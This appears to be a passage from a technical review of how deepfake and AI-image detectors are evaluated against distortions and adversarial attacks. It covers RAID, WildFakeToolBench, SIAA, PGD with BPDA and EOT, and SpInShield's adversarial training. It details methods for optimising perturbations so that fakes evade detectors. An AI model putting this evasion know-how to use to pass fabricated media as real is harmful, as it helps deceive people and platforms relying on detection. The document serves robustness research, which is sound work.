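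*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) compares random noise with optimised perturbations under the same limit on each pixel, so the optimiser could have chosen any of the random noise. The noise lowered the average AUC of seven image detectors by 9.8% to 15.9% of its clean value, depending on the limit. Perturbations optimised against the other six detectors and tested on the seventh lowered it by 64.8% to 86.8%, and by 78.7% at a limit of 16/255. At that same limit, perturbations optimised against the tested detector itself lowered its AUC by at least 93.7%. A test with random noise alone would have badly overestimated these detectors' robustness.

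Athalye and colleagues advise running many attacks, keeping the most damaging one for each image, and averaging over the images. In the example above, this gives 25% instead of 75%. Adding a weak attack can never improve the detector's result under this method. Adding gentle distortions does improve a suite average, which makes averages from different suites hard to compare. The per-item figure applies to an attacker who can find out which change works on each image. An attacker who gets only one try and can't query the detector will do less damage.

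### What the fixed suites measure

The traditional fixed suite consists of JPEG compression, blur and noise at strengths chosen in advance. In *D4*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022) used one to test their detector of AI-generated images. They reported average precision, a ranking measure on which 100% is perfect, of 93% on untouched images, 93% after blurring, 83% after JPEG compression at quality 80 and 78% after added Gaussian noise. Such a test is a reasonable guide to how ordinary handling affects a detector. Anyone can repeat it, and differences between detectors are easy to interpret because every detector faces the same altered images. Here it also exposed a weakness to noise. But it doesn't predict how the detector performs at JPEG quality 40, or when two distortions are combined.

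*WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) has a much longer list of 156 small programs, which a language model wrote from image-editing advice it collected from 220 public web pages. The programs span ten categories, including colour adjustment, resizing and simulated camera effects. No detector influenced how they were written. Li and colleagues applied the programs to 105 generated images, using five settings per program that the language model proposed for each image. They discarded any result whose structural similarity to the original was below 0.75, on a scale where 1 means identical, and tested six detectors on the rest. A program succeeded on an image if any of its remaining settings made the detector label the image real after it had identified the unedited version as fake.

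| Detector | Average program | Best single program | Best per image, from a pool of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 3.22% | 45.54% | 100% |
| SIDA-13B | 4.84% | 25.25% | over 80% |
| FakeShield | 11.60% | 46.88% | over 95% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 21.87% | 66.67% | over 95% |
| CommForensics | 21.77% | 95.83% | 100% |
| AIDE | 23.10% | 100% | 100% |

These are attack success rates, so higher is worse for the detector. FakeVLM looks almost immune in the first column but defenceless in the last. The last column covers every combination of the eight programs with five settings each, up to 1,275 candidates per image, and counts a success if any of them works. Li and colleagues call this an oracle measure and say that it doesn't predict success at the first attempt. They also chose the eight programs by how well they had worked on the same 105 images against five of the detectors. GPT-5.6-Luna,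 a general-purpose model that they prompted to act as a detector, was not used in that choice and still failed on more than 95% of the images, so selection can't fully explain the high success rates.

The benchmark is good at estimating what a person with editing software and no technical knowledge of the detector could achieve, and at showing that detectors fail in different ways. Simulated printing and scanning worked on 25.25% of images against SIDA-13B but on only 3.96% against FakeVLM. When every program in a chain of edits had to run, success peaked at four programs for FakeVLM and three for SIDA-13B, partly because longer chains damaged the image too much to pass the similarity check. The benchmark's main gap is that all 105 images are fakes, so a detector that called everything fake would get a perfect result.

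Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, also try to imitate what happens to images online, but only part of their test is fixed. The processing steps come from a fixed list of resizing, JPEG-style compression and screenshot-like distortions. The attacker then uses PGD to optimise a perturbation that still works after this processing. At each PGD step, the attacker averages the gradient over randomly chosen processing (expectation over transformation), so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one particular compression setting. The perturbation may change pixels by up to 16/255, but only in a horizontal band covering 22% of the image's height, where a meme's caption might go.

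This design tests whether an adversarial perturbation still works after an image has been shared, which neither JPEG tests nor ordinary pixel attacks do. The perturbations did still work, but the size of the effect is uncertain. For a CLIP-based detector with a clean AUC of 0.996, Budhkar and colleagues report an AUC of 0.705 when the attacker optimises a separate perturbation for each image, with 78% of fakes passing as real. With one perturbation shared by many images, the AUC was 0.923 and 34.5% of fakes passed. A second table, for what seems to be the same per-image test, gives 0.938 and 35.6%, much closer to the results for the shared perturbation. The 78% figure is also inconsistent with the reported accuracy of 88.5%, because they describe their data as balanced between real and fake, and a detector that misses 78% of the fakes in a balanced set can't be more than 61% accurate. The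 figures for the shared perturbation are consistent with one another, so they are safer to rely on.

Fixed collections also go out of date. In *Fleet*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that detectors with near-perfect results on GenImage, a standard collection from 2023, did far worse on images from newer commercial generators, even though nobody had attacked those images. One detector's accuracy fell to 0.12% on images from Nano Banana Pro. A detector's result on a fixed suite depends on which generators supplied the fakes as well as on the distortions, so a report that omits the generators is incomplete.

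### Attacks prepared in advance

RAID is a fixed set of adversarial images. Eddoubi and colleagues took 4,800 photographs and 19,200 images from four text-to-image models and perturbed each one nine times, using three attack methods at three pixel limits. This produced 216,000 images, all optimised against a group of seven detectors. A developer tests a new detector by running it on these images, which takes less than an hour.

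The study used seven detectors because perturbations tend to transfer only between related ones. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, perturbations made against one CLIP-based detector lowered the AUC of the other CLIP-based detectors by at least 77.6%, but lowered that of two convolutional detectors by no more than 5.5%. Perturbations made against a group of detectors transferred to every detector left out of the group.

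RAID is a fixed suite for a new detector because its images weren't designed to attack that detector, even if they were adaptive attacks on the original seven. At 16/255, the AUC of nine detectors outside the original group fell by between 12.6% and 81.1%. OmniAID fell the most, from 0.78 to 0.15. The perturbations alter both real and fake images, so an AUC near zero means that the ranking is almost reversed. Eddoubi and colleagues call the relative fall in AUC the "attack success rate", but most other work uses that name for the share of images whose classification changes, so the percentages can't be compared directly with those in most other work.

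They describe RAID as a necessary but not sufficient test. The frozen images lie inside the pixel budget, so a detector that fails on them also fails in the worst case, but one that passes may still have a weakness that nobody searched for. Results for DINOv2, another published backbone, suggest that RAID can miss such weaknesses. At 8/255, the RAID images lowered the AUC of a DINOv2-based detector only from 0.85 to 0.76. Musso and colleagues attacked a different DINOv2-based detector directly at the same limit, and its AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.32. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different images and heads, but the gap is large.

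RAID also shares a weakness with all public test sets. If developers train on its images, a detector may score well only because it has learned those particular perturbations. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to held-out test data in ordinary machine learning. A fixed attack can serve as held-out data only until people start tuning their detectors on it.

The difficulty with D4 is the word "adaptive". Hooda and colleagues had noticed that traces of generation are spread across an image's spatial frequencies, so a classifier can work reasonably well with about 6% of them. They therefore divided the frequencies among four networks without overlap, trained each network on adversarial examples, and combined their outputs by voting. They ranked the frequencies by how much an attack exploited them and assigned them to the networks in turn, so that no network would be an easy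 target.

Because the networks share no frequencies, their gradients are at right angles, and a change that fools one doesn't automatically fool another. Hooda and colleagues analysed a linear approximation of the networks, assuming that all are equally sensitive and that the attacker must fool every one. They proved that the number of independent directions in which an attack of a given size succeeds falls by a factor equal to the number of networks. Under the same assumptions, the smallest successful perturbation for four networks is twice as large as for one, because four equal perturbations at right angles add up to one that is √4 = 2 times as long as each. This makes adversarial examples harder to find by chance, but they still exist, and an attacker needs only one and can use gradients to search for it.

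The main experiment used six black-box attacks, each limited to the detector's verdict and 50,000 queries per image. The best attack on D4 succeeded on 28% of 100 fakes, and the other five on 0% to 8%. For each of the four comparison detectors, at least one attack succeeded on more than 90%. If the attacker may choose the best attack for each image, as Athalye and colleagues advise, the success rate on D4 must lie between 28% (if the other attacks succeeded only on fakes that the best attack also succeeded on) and 49% (if no two attacks succeeded on the same fake). Even 49% would be well below the rates for the comparison detectors.

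Hooda and colleagues also report what they call an "adaptive frequency-peaks attack". It subtracts the average spectrum of real images from the average spectrum of many fakes, then removes an exaggerated version of the difference from each fake. D4's average precision fell from 93% to 92%. But this attack came from earlier work, targets frequency-based detectors in general, and doesn't use D4's weights, verdicts or division of the frequencies. By the definition of Athalye and colleagues, it isn't an adaptive attack on D4. An adaptive attack might spread its changes over all four sets of frequencies and follow the gradient of the combined vote.

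The D4 paper leaves white-box defence to future work, but it does report a gradient-based attack on the same four-network design trained to recognise objects in CIFAR photographs. Accuracy was 59.8% at a perturbation limit of 1/255 and 1.2% at 4/255. The paper suggests that object recognition may lack the redundancy across frequencies found in deepfakes, so D4 might do better at detecting deepfakes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that D4's results against black-box attacks would hold against an attacker with access to its gradients.

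### Partial knowledge

In SIAA, the grey-box attack by Musso and colleagues, the attacker has the published backbone and uses real and fake images to train a small substitute for the unknown head. The substitute learns to place each image near CLIP's text embedding of "this image is real" or "this image is fake". The attacker then uses PGD to move a fake image's features away from the "fake" embedding and towards the "real" one, changing no pixel by more than 8/255.

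With a CLIP backbone, SIAA lowered the detector's AUC from 0.88 to 0.00, as low as a white-box attack did. With a Swin backbone, the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.00. With DINOv2, it stayed higher, at 0.49 after SIAA and 0.32 after the white-box attack.

The paper concludes that knowing the backbone is enough, but in those tests the attacker also had the detector's training images and knew how the developer had varied them during training. Musso and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time for the CLIP detector. Not knowing the number of layers in the head made almost no difference, and with only 100 real and 100 fake training images SIAA still flipped 98.5% of correct verdicts. It flipped 85% when the attacker used a different training collection, and 70% when the attacker also didn't know the training variations. The 70% is the fairest measure of how much knowing the backbone alone helps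 an attacker, although it comes from the backbone on which SIAA worked best. All of these attackers are "grey-box", so the label conveys little about what an attacker knows. If the attacker guesses the wrong backbone, the success rate falls to about 56% when CLIP is mistaken for Swin or the reverse, and to 8–10% when the target uses DINOv2.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, varied the attacker's knowledge more systematically. The name comes from an existing scheme based on whether the attacker's substitute shares the target's dataset source, model architecture and balance of classes. They kept the balance equal and varied the other two, with five face-forgery detectors and three attacks. PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) work on pixels, while FPBA works on both pixels and frequencies. The table gives the share of attacked images that the target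 misclassified.

| Case | Substitute's architecture | Attacked images from | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | FaceForensics++ | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| C3 | different | FaceForensics++ | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| C5 | same | Celeb-DF | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| C7 | different | Celeb-DF | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

The first two rows show clearly that an attacker with the wrong architecture loses between 10 and 26 percentage points. The other two rows, C5 and C7, change the source of the attacked images, but the attacker keeps the defender's training data, because Serrano and colleagues trained every substitute and every target on FaceForensics++. These rows therefore don't support their conclusion that an attacker doesn't need the defender's kind of data. The figures fit this reading, as all three attacks did slightly better with a different architecture (C7) than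 with the same one (C5), which would be strange if C5 were the better-informed attacker.

They then retrained the detectors on adversarial images, and average attack success in C1, the "white-box" case, fell from 85.7% to 16.1% with the best method. But the attack images were still made against the original, undefended detectors, so the test was no longer white-box or adaptive, although it kept the "white-box" label. A new attack on the retrained detectors could well succeed more often than 16.1%. Retraining also made the detectors more vulnerable in C5, where average attack success rose from 53% to 66.1% after training on FGSM images.

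### "Adapted" and "adaptive"

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues think that "adaptive" covers too much. They propose "adapted" for an attack tailored once to a known defence and then run with fixed settings. They reserve "adaptive", or "self-adaptive", for an attack that keeps adjusting its settings and evasion methods according to how the target responds. One of their examples is HopSkipJump, a black-box attack with adjustable settings such as step size. Against a defence that rejects similar queries, the attacker might also rotate or shift each image. The idea of using rotation is the adapted part, and the attack becomes adaptive when it learns by trial and error how far to rotate while also tuning the step size. They use reinforcement learning for this, and report that the resulting attacks outperformed standard black-box attacks and OARS.

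The distinction matters most when the defence also reacts, as Blacklight does by rejecting queries. A detector that always returns the same score for the same video gives the attacker less to react to, but the choice of attack settings can still decide the result, and badly chosen settings make the detector look stronger than it is. Gu and colleagues' test of SpInShield looks adapted in this sense, because the search follows the detector's gradient afresh for each video but the objective and limits stay the same throughout. Most researchers still call both kinds adaptive, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether anyone changed the attack in response to the first attempt's result.

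## Optimising the mask step by step

Gu and colleagues define their adaptive attack in one formula. For a video X with correct label y, the attacker looks for the log-amplitude perturbation Δ that maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(f_\theta(\mathcal{T}_\Delta(X)),\,y\big)-\lambda_{\text{smooth}}\|\nabla_\omega\Delta\|_2^2-\lambda_{\text{norm}}\|\Delta\|_2^2,\qquad |\Delta(k)|\le 0.5$$

Here T_Δ(X) is the masked video and f_θ is the detector, whose weights θ stay fixed.

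### The terms of the objective

The first term is the detector's classification loss, the same quantity that training minimises. For a fake, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to "fake". The loss is 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 3.0 when it is 0.05. For a genuine video, the formula uses the probability of "real", so maximising the loss pushes the detector's output towards "fake".

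The second term penalises abrupt changes in Δ between neighbouring frequencies. With only a few separate frequencies, ∇_ωΔ is the list of differences between neighbouring entries of Δ, and the penalty is the sum of their squares times a weight, λ_smooth. The third term penalises the overall size of Δ and is the sum of its squared entries times another weight, λ_norm. The table compares the unweighted penalties for four masks over the eight free frequencies of a 16-frame clip.

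| Mask | Squared differences, summed | Squared entries, summed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 everywhere | 0 | 2 |
| Even slope from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 at one middle frequency, 0 elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 in alternation | 7 | 2 |

(If the fixed zero at DC counts as a neighbour, every mask except the third pays another 0.25 in the first column.)

The weights set how much damage the attacker will give up for a smoother or smaller mask. Gu and colleagues state neither weight, so the attack cannot be repeated exactly from the paper alone. The limit of ±0.5, by contrast, applies however much extra damage the attacker could do by exceeding it.

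Attacks commonly use either a limit or a penalty. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes both. PGD limits the size of the change and maximises the loss within that limit. Carlini and Wagner's method instead subtracts λ times the size of the change from the loss, and tries different values of λ to find the smallest change that works. SpInShield's attacker uses a limit and two penalties.

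A similar attack on photographs relies on a penalty alone. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, multiply the magnitude of each spatial frequency by an adjustable number and penalise the resulting difference in pixels. They use no exponential, so a multiplier can go negative, in which case they set the magnitude to zero. Their attacker can therefore delete a frequency completely, which an exponential gain can't do. The drawback is that once a multiplier is below zero, small changes to it have no effect on the image, and the classifier's gradient can't bring it back. (Anyone who reimplements the attack should check the sign of the classification loss in their printed formula. As written, minimising it would help the classifier, although their text makes clear that they intend the opposite.)

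### The loop

The search is PGD applied to log-amplitudes instead of pixels:

1. Choose a random Δ within ±0.5, with Δ(0) at zero.
2. Apply the mask, rebuild and clip the frames, run the detector and compute the objective.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to each entry of Δ.
4. Move Δ by a step of 0.05 in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Reset any entry that has passed −0.5 or 0.5 to that limit. This is the projection.
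6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds.
7. Start again from a new random Δ, ten times in all, and keep the most damaging mask.

Restarts help because a deep network's loss can have many separate peaks, and a search that only climbs will stop at the nearest one. It makes sense to compare the ten results by classification loss alone, because under the full objective a smooth mask could score higher than a more damaging one.

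SpInShield was trained against a quicker, less thorough search. During training, a small network chose each mask in one pass. Gu and colleagues updated this network once per batch of 16, so it had to learn a general rule. The attacker in the adaptive test, by contrast, works on one video at a time against a fixed detector.

### The gradient for one frequency

Step 3 needs to know how much the loss would rise if Δ(k) rose slightly. A masked pixel is a sum of oscillations, each multiplied by its gain:

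$$\hat x_p(t)=\sum_k e^{\Delta(k)}\,c_{p,k}(t)$$

where c_{p,k}(t) is the part of pixel p's original signal at frequency k. The derivative of an exponential is the exponential itself. So if Δ(k) rises by a tiny amount, the pixel changes by that amount times e^Δ(k) c_{p,k}(t), which is simply the component at frequency k as it currently stands in the masked video.

The detector's input gradient, g_p(t), gives the rise in loss per unit of extra brightness at pixel p in frame t. Multiplying the two and adding up over all frames, and over all pixels that share the gain, gives

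$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}}{\partial \Delta(k)}=\sum_{p}\sum_{t} g_p(t)\,e^{\Delta(k)}c_{p,k}(t)$$

This sum of products, called an inner product, is large and positive when the current component rises and falls in step with the changes that would raise the loss. For one of SpInShield's patches, with 2,352 colour signals of 16 frames each, the sum has 37,632 products. Ordinary deep-learning software computes the gradients for all frequencies and patches in one backward pass through the detector.

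Some limits on the attack follow from the formula. A frequency with no amplitude has a gradient of zero, so the attacker has nothing to adjust. When pixels share a gain, their contributions can partly cancel, for example if a stronger oscillation would raise the loss at the corner of an eye and lower it on the cheek beside it. Values that the program has clipped to black or white contribute nothing, because they would stay clipped if the gain changed slightly.

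The two penalties also add simple terms. The size penalty pulls each entry of Δ towards zero, and the smoothness penalty pulls it towards the average of its neighbours.

### A linear detector with two frequencies

A patch has brightness 13, 11, 13, 3 over four frames, as in an earlier example. An invented detector computes a score by dividing the second frame's brightness by 3, then subtracting 8/3 and a sixth of the fourth frame's brightness. A positive score means "fake". Here the score is 11/3 − 8/3 − 3/6 = 0.5, so the detector classifies the patch as fake.

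The four frames are the sum of a mean of 10, a slow oscillation (0, 4, 0, −4) and a flicker (3, −3, 3, −3). Because the detector is linear, its score splits the same way:

- the mean, together with the constant −8/3: −1
- the slow oscillation: 4/3 + 4/6 = 2
- the flicker: −3/3 + 3/6 = −0.5

The last two figures are also inner products of the kind just derived. The score's gradient with respect to the frames is (0, 1/3, 0, −1/6), and multiplying it by each oscillation, frame by frame, gives 2 and −0.5. The slow oscillation is evidence for "fake" and the flicker is evidence for "real", so an attacker who wants the fake to pass should weaken the first and strengthen the second. With a mask, the score is

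$$s=-1+2e^{\Delta_1}-0.5e^{\Delta_2}$$

Each gain affects only its own term, so the best mask sets both gains to their limits, Δ₁ = −0.5 and Δ₂ = 0.5. The score becomes −1 + 1.21 − 0.82 = −0.61, and the detector classifies the patch as real. The frames are now 14.95, 7.48, 14.95 and 2.63.

A linear detector, unlike a deep network, doesn't require a search at all. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) derives a comparable one-step solution for linear models when the attacker adds a bounded change to each Fourier coefficient. The loop reaches the same answer on the toy detector, starting from no mask and ignoring the penalties:

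| Steps taken | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| 10 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.61 |

An eleventh step would take the entries to −0.55 and 0.55, and the projection would return them to the limits.

The table assumes that every entry moves by the full 0.05 whatever the size of its gradient, which is how Tramèr and colleagues describe PGD for this kind of limit. Gu and colleagues don't say whether they do this. If the step were 0.05 times the gradient of the loss, the first move would be 0.038 for Δ₁ and 0.009 for Δ₂.

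They don't give the number of steps either. An entry that starts at one limit needs 20 full steps to reach the other. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which tests a method for cleaning images before classification, sets the step size for its 200-step attack so that the steps add up to 2.5 times the limit. By the same rule, the attack here would need 25 steps.

With too few steps, an attack can't reach its stated limit. In *Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested their detector MoDA using white-box PGD with a limit of 5/255 per pixel and three steps of 1/255. Starting from the clean frame, these steps can change a pixel by at most 3/255, so the reported accuracy of 39.4% applies to a smaller limit than the one stated. Their attack through a substitute model took ten steps and could reach the full limit.

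The toy detector also shows why a notch can backfire. Removing the flicker raises the score from 0.5 to 1.0, because the flicker was the only evidence that the patch was real. Removing the slow oscillation would lower the score to −1.5, but the ±0.5 limit rules out a gain of zero. The frequencies that matter also vary between networks. When Amerehi and Healy attacked three image classifiers, the changes fell mostly on high frequencies for ResNet-50 but on middle and low frequencies for ViT-B and Swin-B. A notch that works against one detector may therefore have no effect on another, or even help it.

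### Steps without a usable gradient

So far every operation between the mask and the score has had a gradient. Gu and colleagues apply their fixed distortions directly to the cropped face. If the adaptive mask is applied at the same point, gradients still pass back through the inverse transform, the clipping and the network, except at clipped values. An attacker who wants the mask to work on a stored video also has to account for compression and for rounding to whole brightness levels.

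Rounding alone stops the toy attack. After one step the frames are 13.15, 10.65, 13.15 and 3.04, which round back to 13, 11, 13 and 3, so the score doesn't change. A rounding function is flat nearly everywhere, so its true gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction.

The standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attacker uses the real rounding to compute the score and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. If the operation leaves its input nearly unchanged, as rounding does, the substitute can be the identity, so the gradient calculation skips the operation. With BPDA, the attacker in the toy case would take a second step. The second frame falls to 10.30, rounds to 10, and the score drops to 0.17. At the limits, the rounded frames are 15, 7, 15 and 3, and the score is −0.83.

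The substitute should be used only to calculate the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using it to calculate the score as well made the attack much weaker or useless, because the attacker was then optimising against a different system. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps.

Attackers also use BPDA to save time and memory. Some defences run a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each image before classifying it. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) notes that the exact gradient through such a model takes a great deal of both to compute, so the usual attack computes the gradient as if the cleaning left the image unchanged. This is reasonable only while the output stays close to the input. One of Gu and colleagues' compression tests converts videos from 25 frames per second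 to 10 and back. The resulting frames may differ a lot from the originals wherever the face moves, so an attacker would do better with a smooth approximation of the conversion, such as averaging neighbouring frames.

Because an amplitude mask has so few adjustable numbers, an attacker can also estimate the gradient by nudging each gain up and down and rerunning the detector, provided the nudges are large enough not to be lost to rounding. Each estimate takes 16 runs for a mask with eight gains and 1,024 for one with 512, compared with about 4.8 million for independent changes to every colour value in the clip. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only a model's scores or verdicts sometimes work better than those using its gradients when the loss is hard to differentiate.

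Athalye and colleagues also describe gradients that vanish or explode when a defence repeats a calculation many times. They solve this by rewriting the input in terms of other variables, chosen so that the repeated calculation leaves the input unchanged and can be skipped. They examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on some kind of unusable gradient. Using remedies like this one, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

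### Randomness

If a detector resizes its input at random or adds noise, its gradient changes every time it runs. Suppose the true average gradient for some frequency is +1, but each run gives +3 or −1 with equal probability. An attacker who uses one run per step moves in the wrong direction half the time.

Expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging that Budhkar and colleagues used for random image processing, works here too, with n runs per step:

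$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f_{r_i}(x)$$

where r stands for the detector's random choices. With 20 runs, the average in this example points the wrong way only about 0.6% of the time. The cost is 20 times as much computation at every step.

Recent evaluations still combine EOT with BPDA. *PurSAMERE* tests one attack in which the attacker knows the random seed, which makes the defence deterministic, and another that averages the gradient over independent runs. *DIGN* (2026), a defence that combines random noise with a filter, is tested with a shortcut. The attacker switches the noise off during the search, treats the filter as the identity when computing gradients, and then measures accuracy with the noise back on. A second attack uses only the model's scores and averages each score over 20 runs. The classifier's accuracy was 75.81% under the first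 attack and 75.69% under the second.

Averaging can't correct an error that is the same in every run. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that relies on this by distorting the scores it returns in a consistent direction. An attacker who can only query the model still follows the distorted scores, however many answers they average. A white-box attacker could take the gradient of the underlying model instead.

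SpInShield has no randomness at test time that would require EOT. It takes clips at evenly spaced points in the video, and Gu and colleagues remove the mask-generating network after training.

### Ten clips, one score

SpInShield's score for a video is the average of the "fake" probabilities of ten clips. If each clip has its own mask, the attacker can optimise each mask separately, because lowering any one probability lowers the average. If all ten clips share a mask, the attacker must add up its effects on all of them before each step, and a change that lowers the probability for one clip may raise it for another. With 20 steps and ten restarts, either version takes 2,000 forward and backward passes per video.

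Ten clips of 16 frames make up 6.4 seconds of footage at 25 frames per second. In a shorter video, some clips must overlap, and separate masks would then produce different versions of the same frame.

When the clips share a mask, the attacker should also use the loss of the average probability, not the average of the ten losses. Suppose a video has two clips, and one mask gives them "fake" probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9, while another gives 0.3 and 0.3. The second mask is better for the attacker because the video's score is 0.30 instead of 0.45. But the average loss is 3.5 for the first mask and 1.2 for the second, because the logarithm adds a lot of loss when an already fooled clip drops from 0.01 to 0.001. The loss of the average probability ranks the masks correctly, at 0.80 for the first and 1.20 for the second. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means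 a stronger attack, and they found that many published evaluations used inconsistent losses. Gu and colleagues' formula refers only to "an input video", so it could mean either calculation.

### What the smoothness penalty costs

The most damaging distortion may be a narrow one, like the temporal notches that badly weakened some detectors when Gu and colleagues searched for weak points. The ±0.5 limit already rules out a true notch. The smoothness penalty discourages even a shallow one but is zero for an equal cut at every frequency.

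The toy detector shows how much smoothing can weaken the attack. Its best mask without smoothing lowers one frequency and raises the next, which is the most abrupt change the limit allows. Suppose a logistic function turns the score into a probability, λ_smooth is 0.3, and there is no size penalty. The objective is then highest at Δ₁ = −0.5 and Δ₂ = −0.06, where the score is −0.26 instead of −0.61, so the mask lowers the score by about a third less. A very large λ_smooth would force both gains to be equal, and the score could fall no lower than −0.09. All three masks succeed against a detector with a threshold at zero, but their AUCs would differ because AUC depends on how far each fake falls in the ranking.

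The fixed tests give slight evidence that abrupt masks do more harm than smooth ones, but the tests aren't matched in strength. Spectral tilt changes the log-amplitudes along a smooth curve, while another test adds independent random noise to each frequency. AUC was lower under the noise than under the tilt for all ten comparison detectors, by 2.1 to 3.5 percentage points, and for SpInShield, by 1.0 point. The noise was slightly milder by a measure of perceived difference, but it changed pixel values more on average, so the gap may not be due to abruptness.

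The penalty might not weaken the attack much, because an oscillation that falls between two of the transform's frequencies shows up in both. For instance, a forgery trace at 4 cycles per second would appear mainly at 3.1 and 4.7, and a fairly smooth mask could weaken both. How much this helps depends on where the traces lie and on the penalty's unstated weight.

Gu and colleagues don't explain why they included the penalty. Smooth masks may look more like the effects of ordinary video processing, which would justify the penalty if the aim were to imitate those effects. But the training network had no smoothness penalty, so in this respect the attacker is more restricted than the adversary that SpInShield trained against. Tramèr and colleagues advise leaving unnecessary terms out of an attack's loss. It would be easy to measure how much the penalty weakens the attack by rerunning it with λ_smooth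 at zero, since every mask within ±0.5 satisfies the stated limit, however jagged.

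## The SpInShield experiment: fixed and adaptive results compared

Gu and colleagues suspected that existing video detectors depended less on how a face moves than on the amplitudes of particular temporal frequencies, which compression or an attacker can change. Before building SpInShield, they looked for this weakness in nine detectors. They then designed a training method to reduce that dependence and tested the new detector with fixed distortions, ordinary video processing and the adaptive attack.

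### Nine detectors and a notch

For the diagnosis, Gu and colleagues used FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated faces from which the detectors' training data also came. They applied a temporal notch to the videos and measured each detector's AUC with the notch at various positions in the spectrum.

| How the detector combines frames | Detectors | Largest fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|
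| Recurrent: one frame at a time, with a running memory | SLF, NACO, AFW | 41.2% |
| Convolutional: filters that span neighbouring frames | DFD-FCG, FTCN, AltFreezing | 36.8% |
| Transformer: compares all frames with one another | FakeSTormer, PTFD, TALL | 30.6% |

These falls are relative, so a 41.2% fall would take an AUC of 95% to about 56%. Each figure is the worst in its group, so the table doesn't show that recurrent detectors are weaker in general.

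As with any amplitude mask, a detector's AUC could fall under a notch because the detector lost a shortcut or because it lost real evidence. SpInShield's AUC stayed stable under the same notches, so the filtered videos must still have contained enough evidence to tell fakes from genuine videos, and the other detectors weren't using it.

Gu and colleagues also considered whether skipped frames could be responsible. Skipped frames cause small jumps in a video, which a detector might learn to recognise as a signature of one collection. When they deleted random frames from 484 videos in another collection, DeeperForensics, the total power of the non-DC frequencies rose by a median of only 2.12%, with increases at every frequency. They concluded that skipped frames were unlikely to be the whole explanation, though they couldn't exclude some contribution.

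### Training against a learned mask

SpInShield's training is a contest between two networks. The first, the generator, is the small network that chooses the training masks. Its gain for each patch and frequency is

$$g=\exp\big(0.6\,\tanh(G)\big)$$

Here G is the generator's raw output. The tanh function keeps any number between −1 and 1, so the gain lies between 0.55 and 1.82, a slightly wider range than the adaptive attacker has. The generator's training maximises

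$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(X_{\text{mask}})+0.5\,\mathrm{MMD}-0.05\,\overline{(g-1)^2}$$

The first term is the detector's classification loss on masked clips. The second, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how much the detector's internal features for masked clips, as a group, differ from those for clean clips. It rewards a mask that disturbs the features even when the verdict stays the same. The third is a mild penalty on the average squared distance of the gains from 1. It slightly favours cuts, because the squared distance is 0.68 for the largest boost and only 0.20 for the largest cut.

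The second network is the detector, built on VideoMAE V2. It processes both the clean clip X and the masked copy, and its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(X)+\mathcal{L}_{CE}(X_{\text{mask}})+0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}}+0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{blind}}$$

The first two terms reward correct answers on both versions. The other two train the detector to ignore the difference between the versions, one through its verdicts and the other through its features.

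The verdict term compares the detector's probabilities for the clean clip, p, with those for the masked clip, q:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}}=\tfrac12\big(D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. Suppose the detector gives a clean fake a 0.9 probability of being fake. If it gives the masked copy 0.85, the term is about 0.01. If it gives the copy 0.6, the term is 0.27, even though both verdicts are still correct.

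The feature term uses a third, very small network, the discriminator, which is trained to predict from the detector's features whether a clip was masked. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient passing from the discriminator back to the detector. The same calculation therefore improves the discriminator's predictions and changes the detector's features to make prediction harder. If the training worked perfectly, the features would contain no information about the mask.

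Gu and colleagues argue that the detector needs both terms. The discriminator makes clean and masked clips look alike as groups, but an individual video's features may still shift, and a small shift could change the final classification layer's verdict. The verdict term works on each video separately.

Training alternates between the generator and the detector, with one update each per batch, for 20 passes through the training data. This takes about six hours on a single data-centre graphics processor. Only the detector remains after training, so SpInShield takes no more computation to run than an ordinary network of the same size.

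### Clean videos and the four fixed distortions

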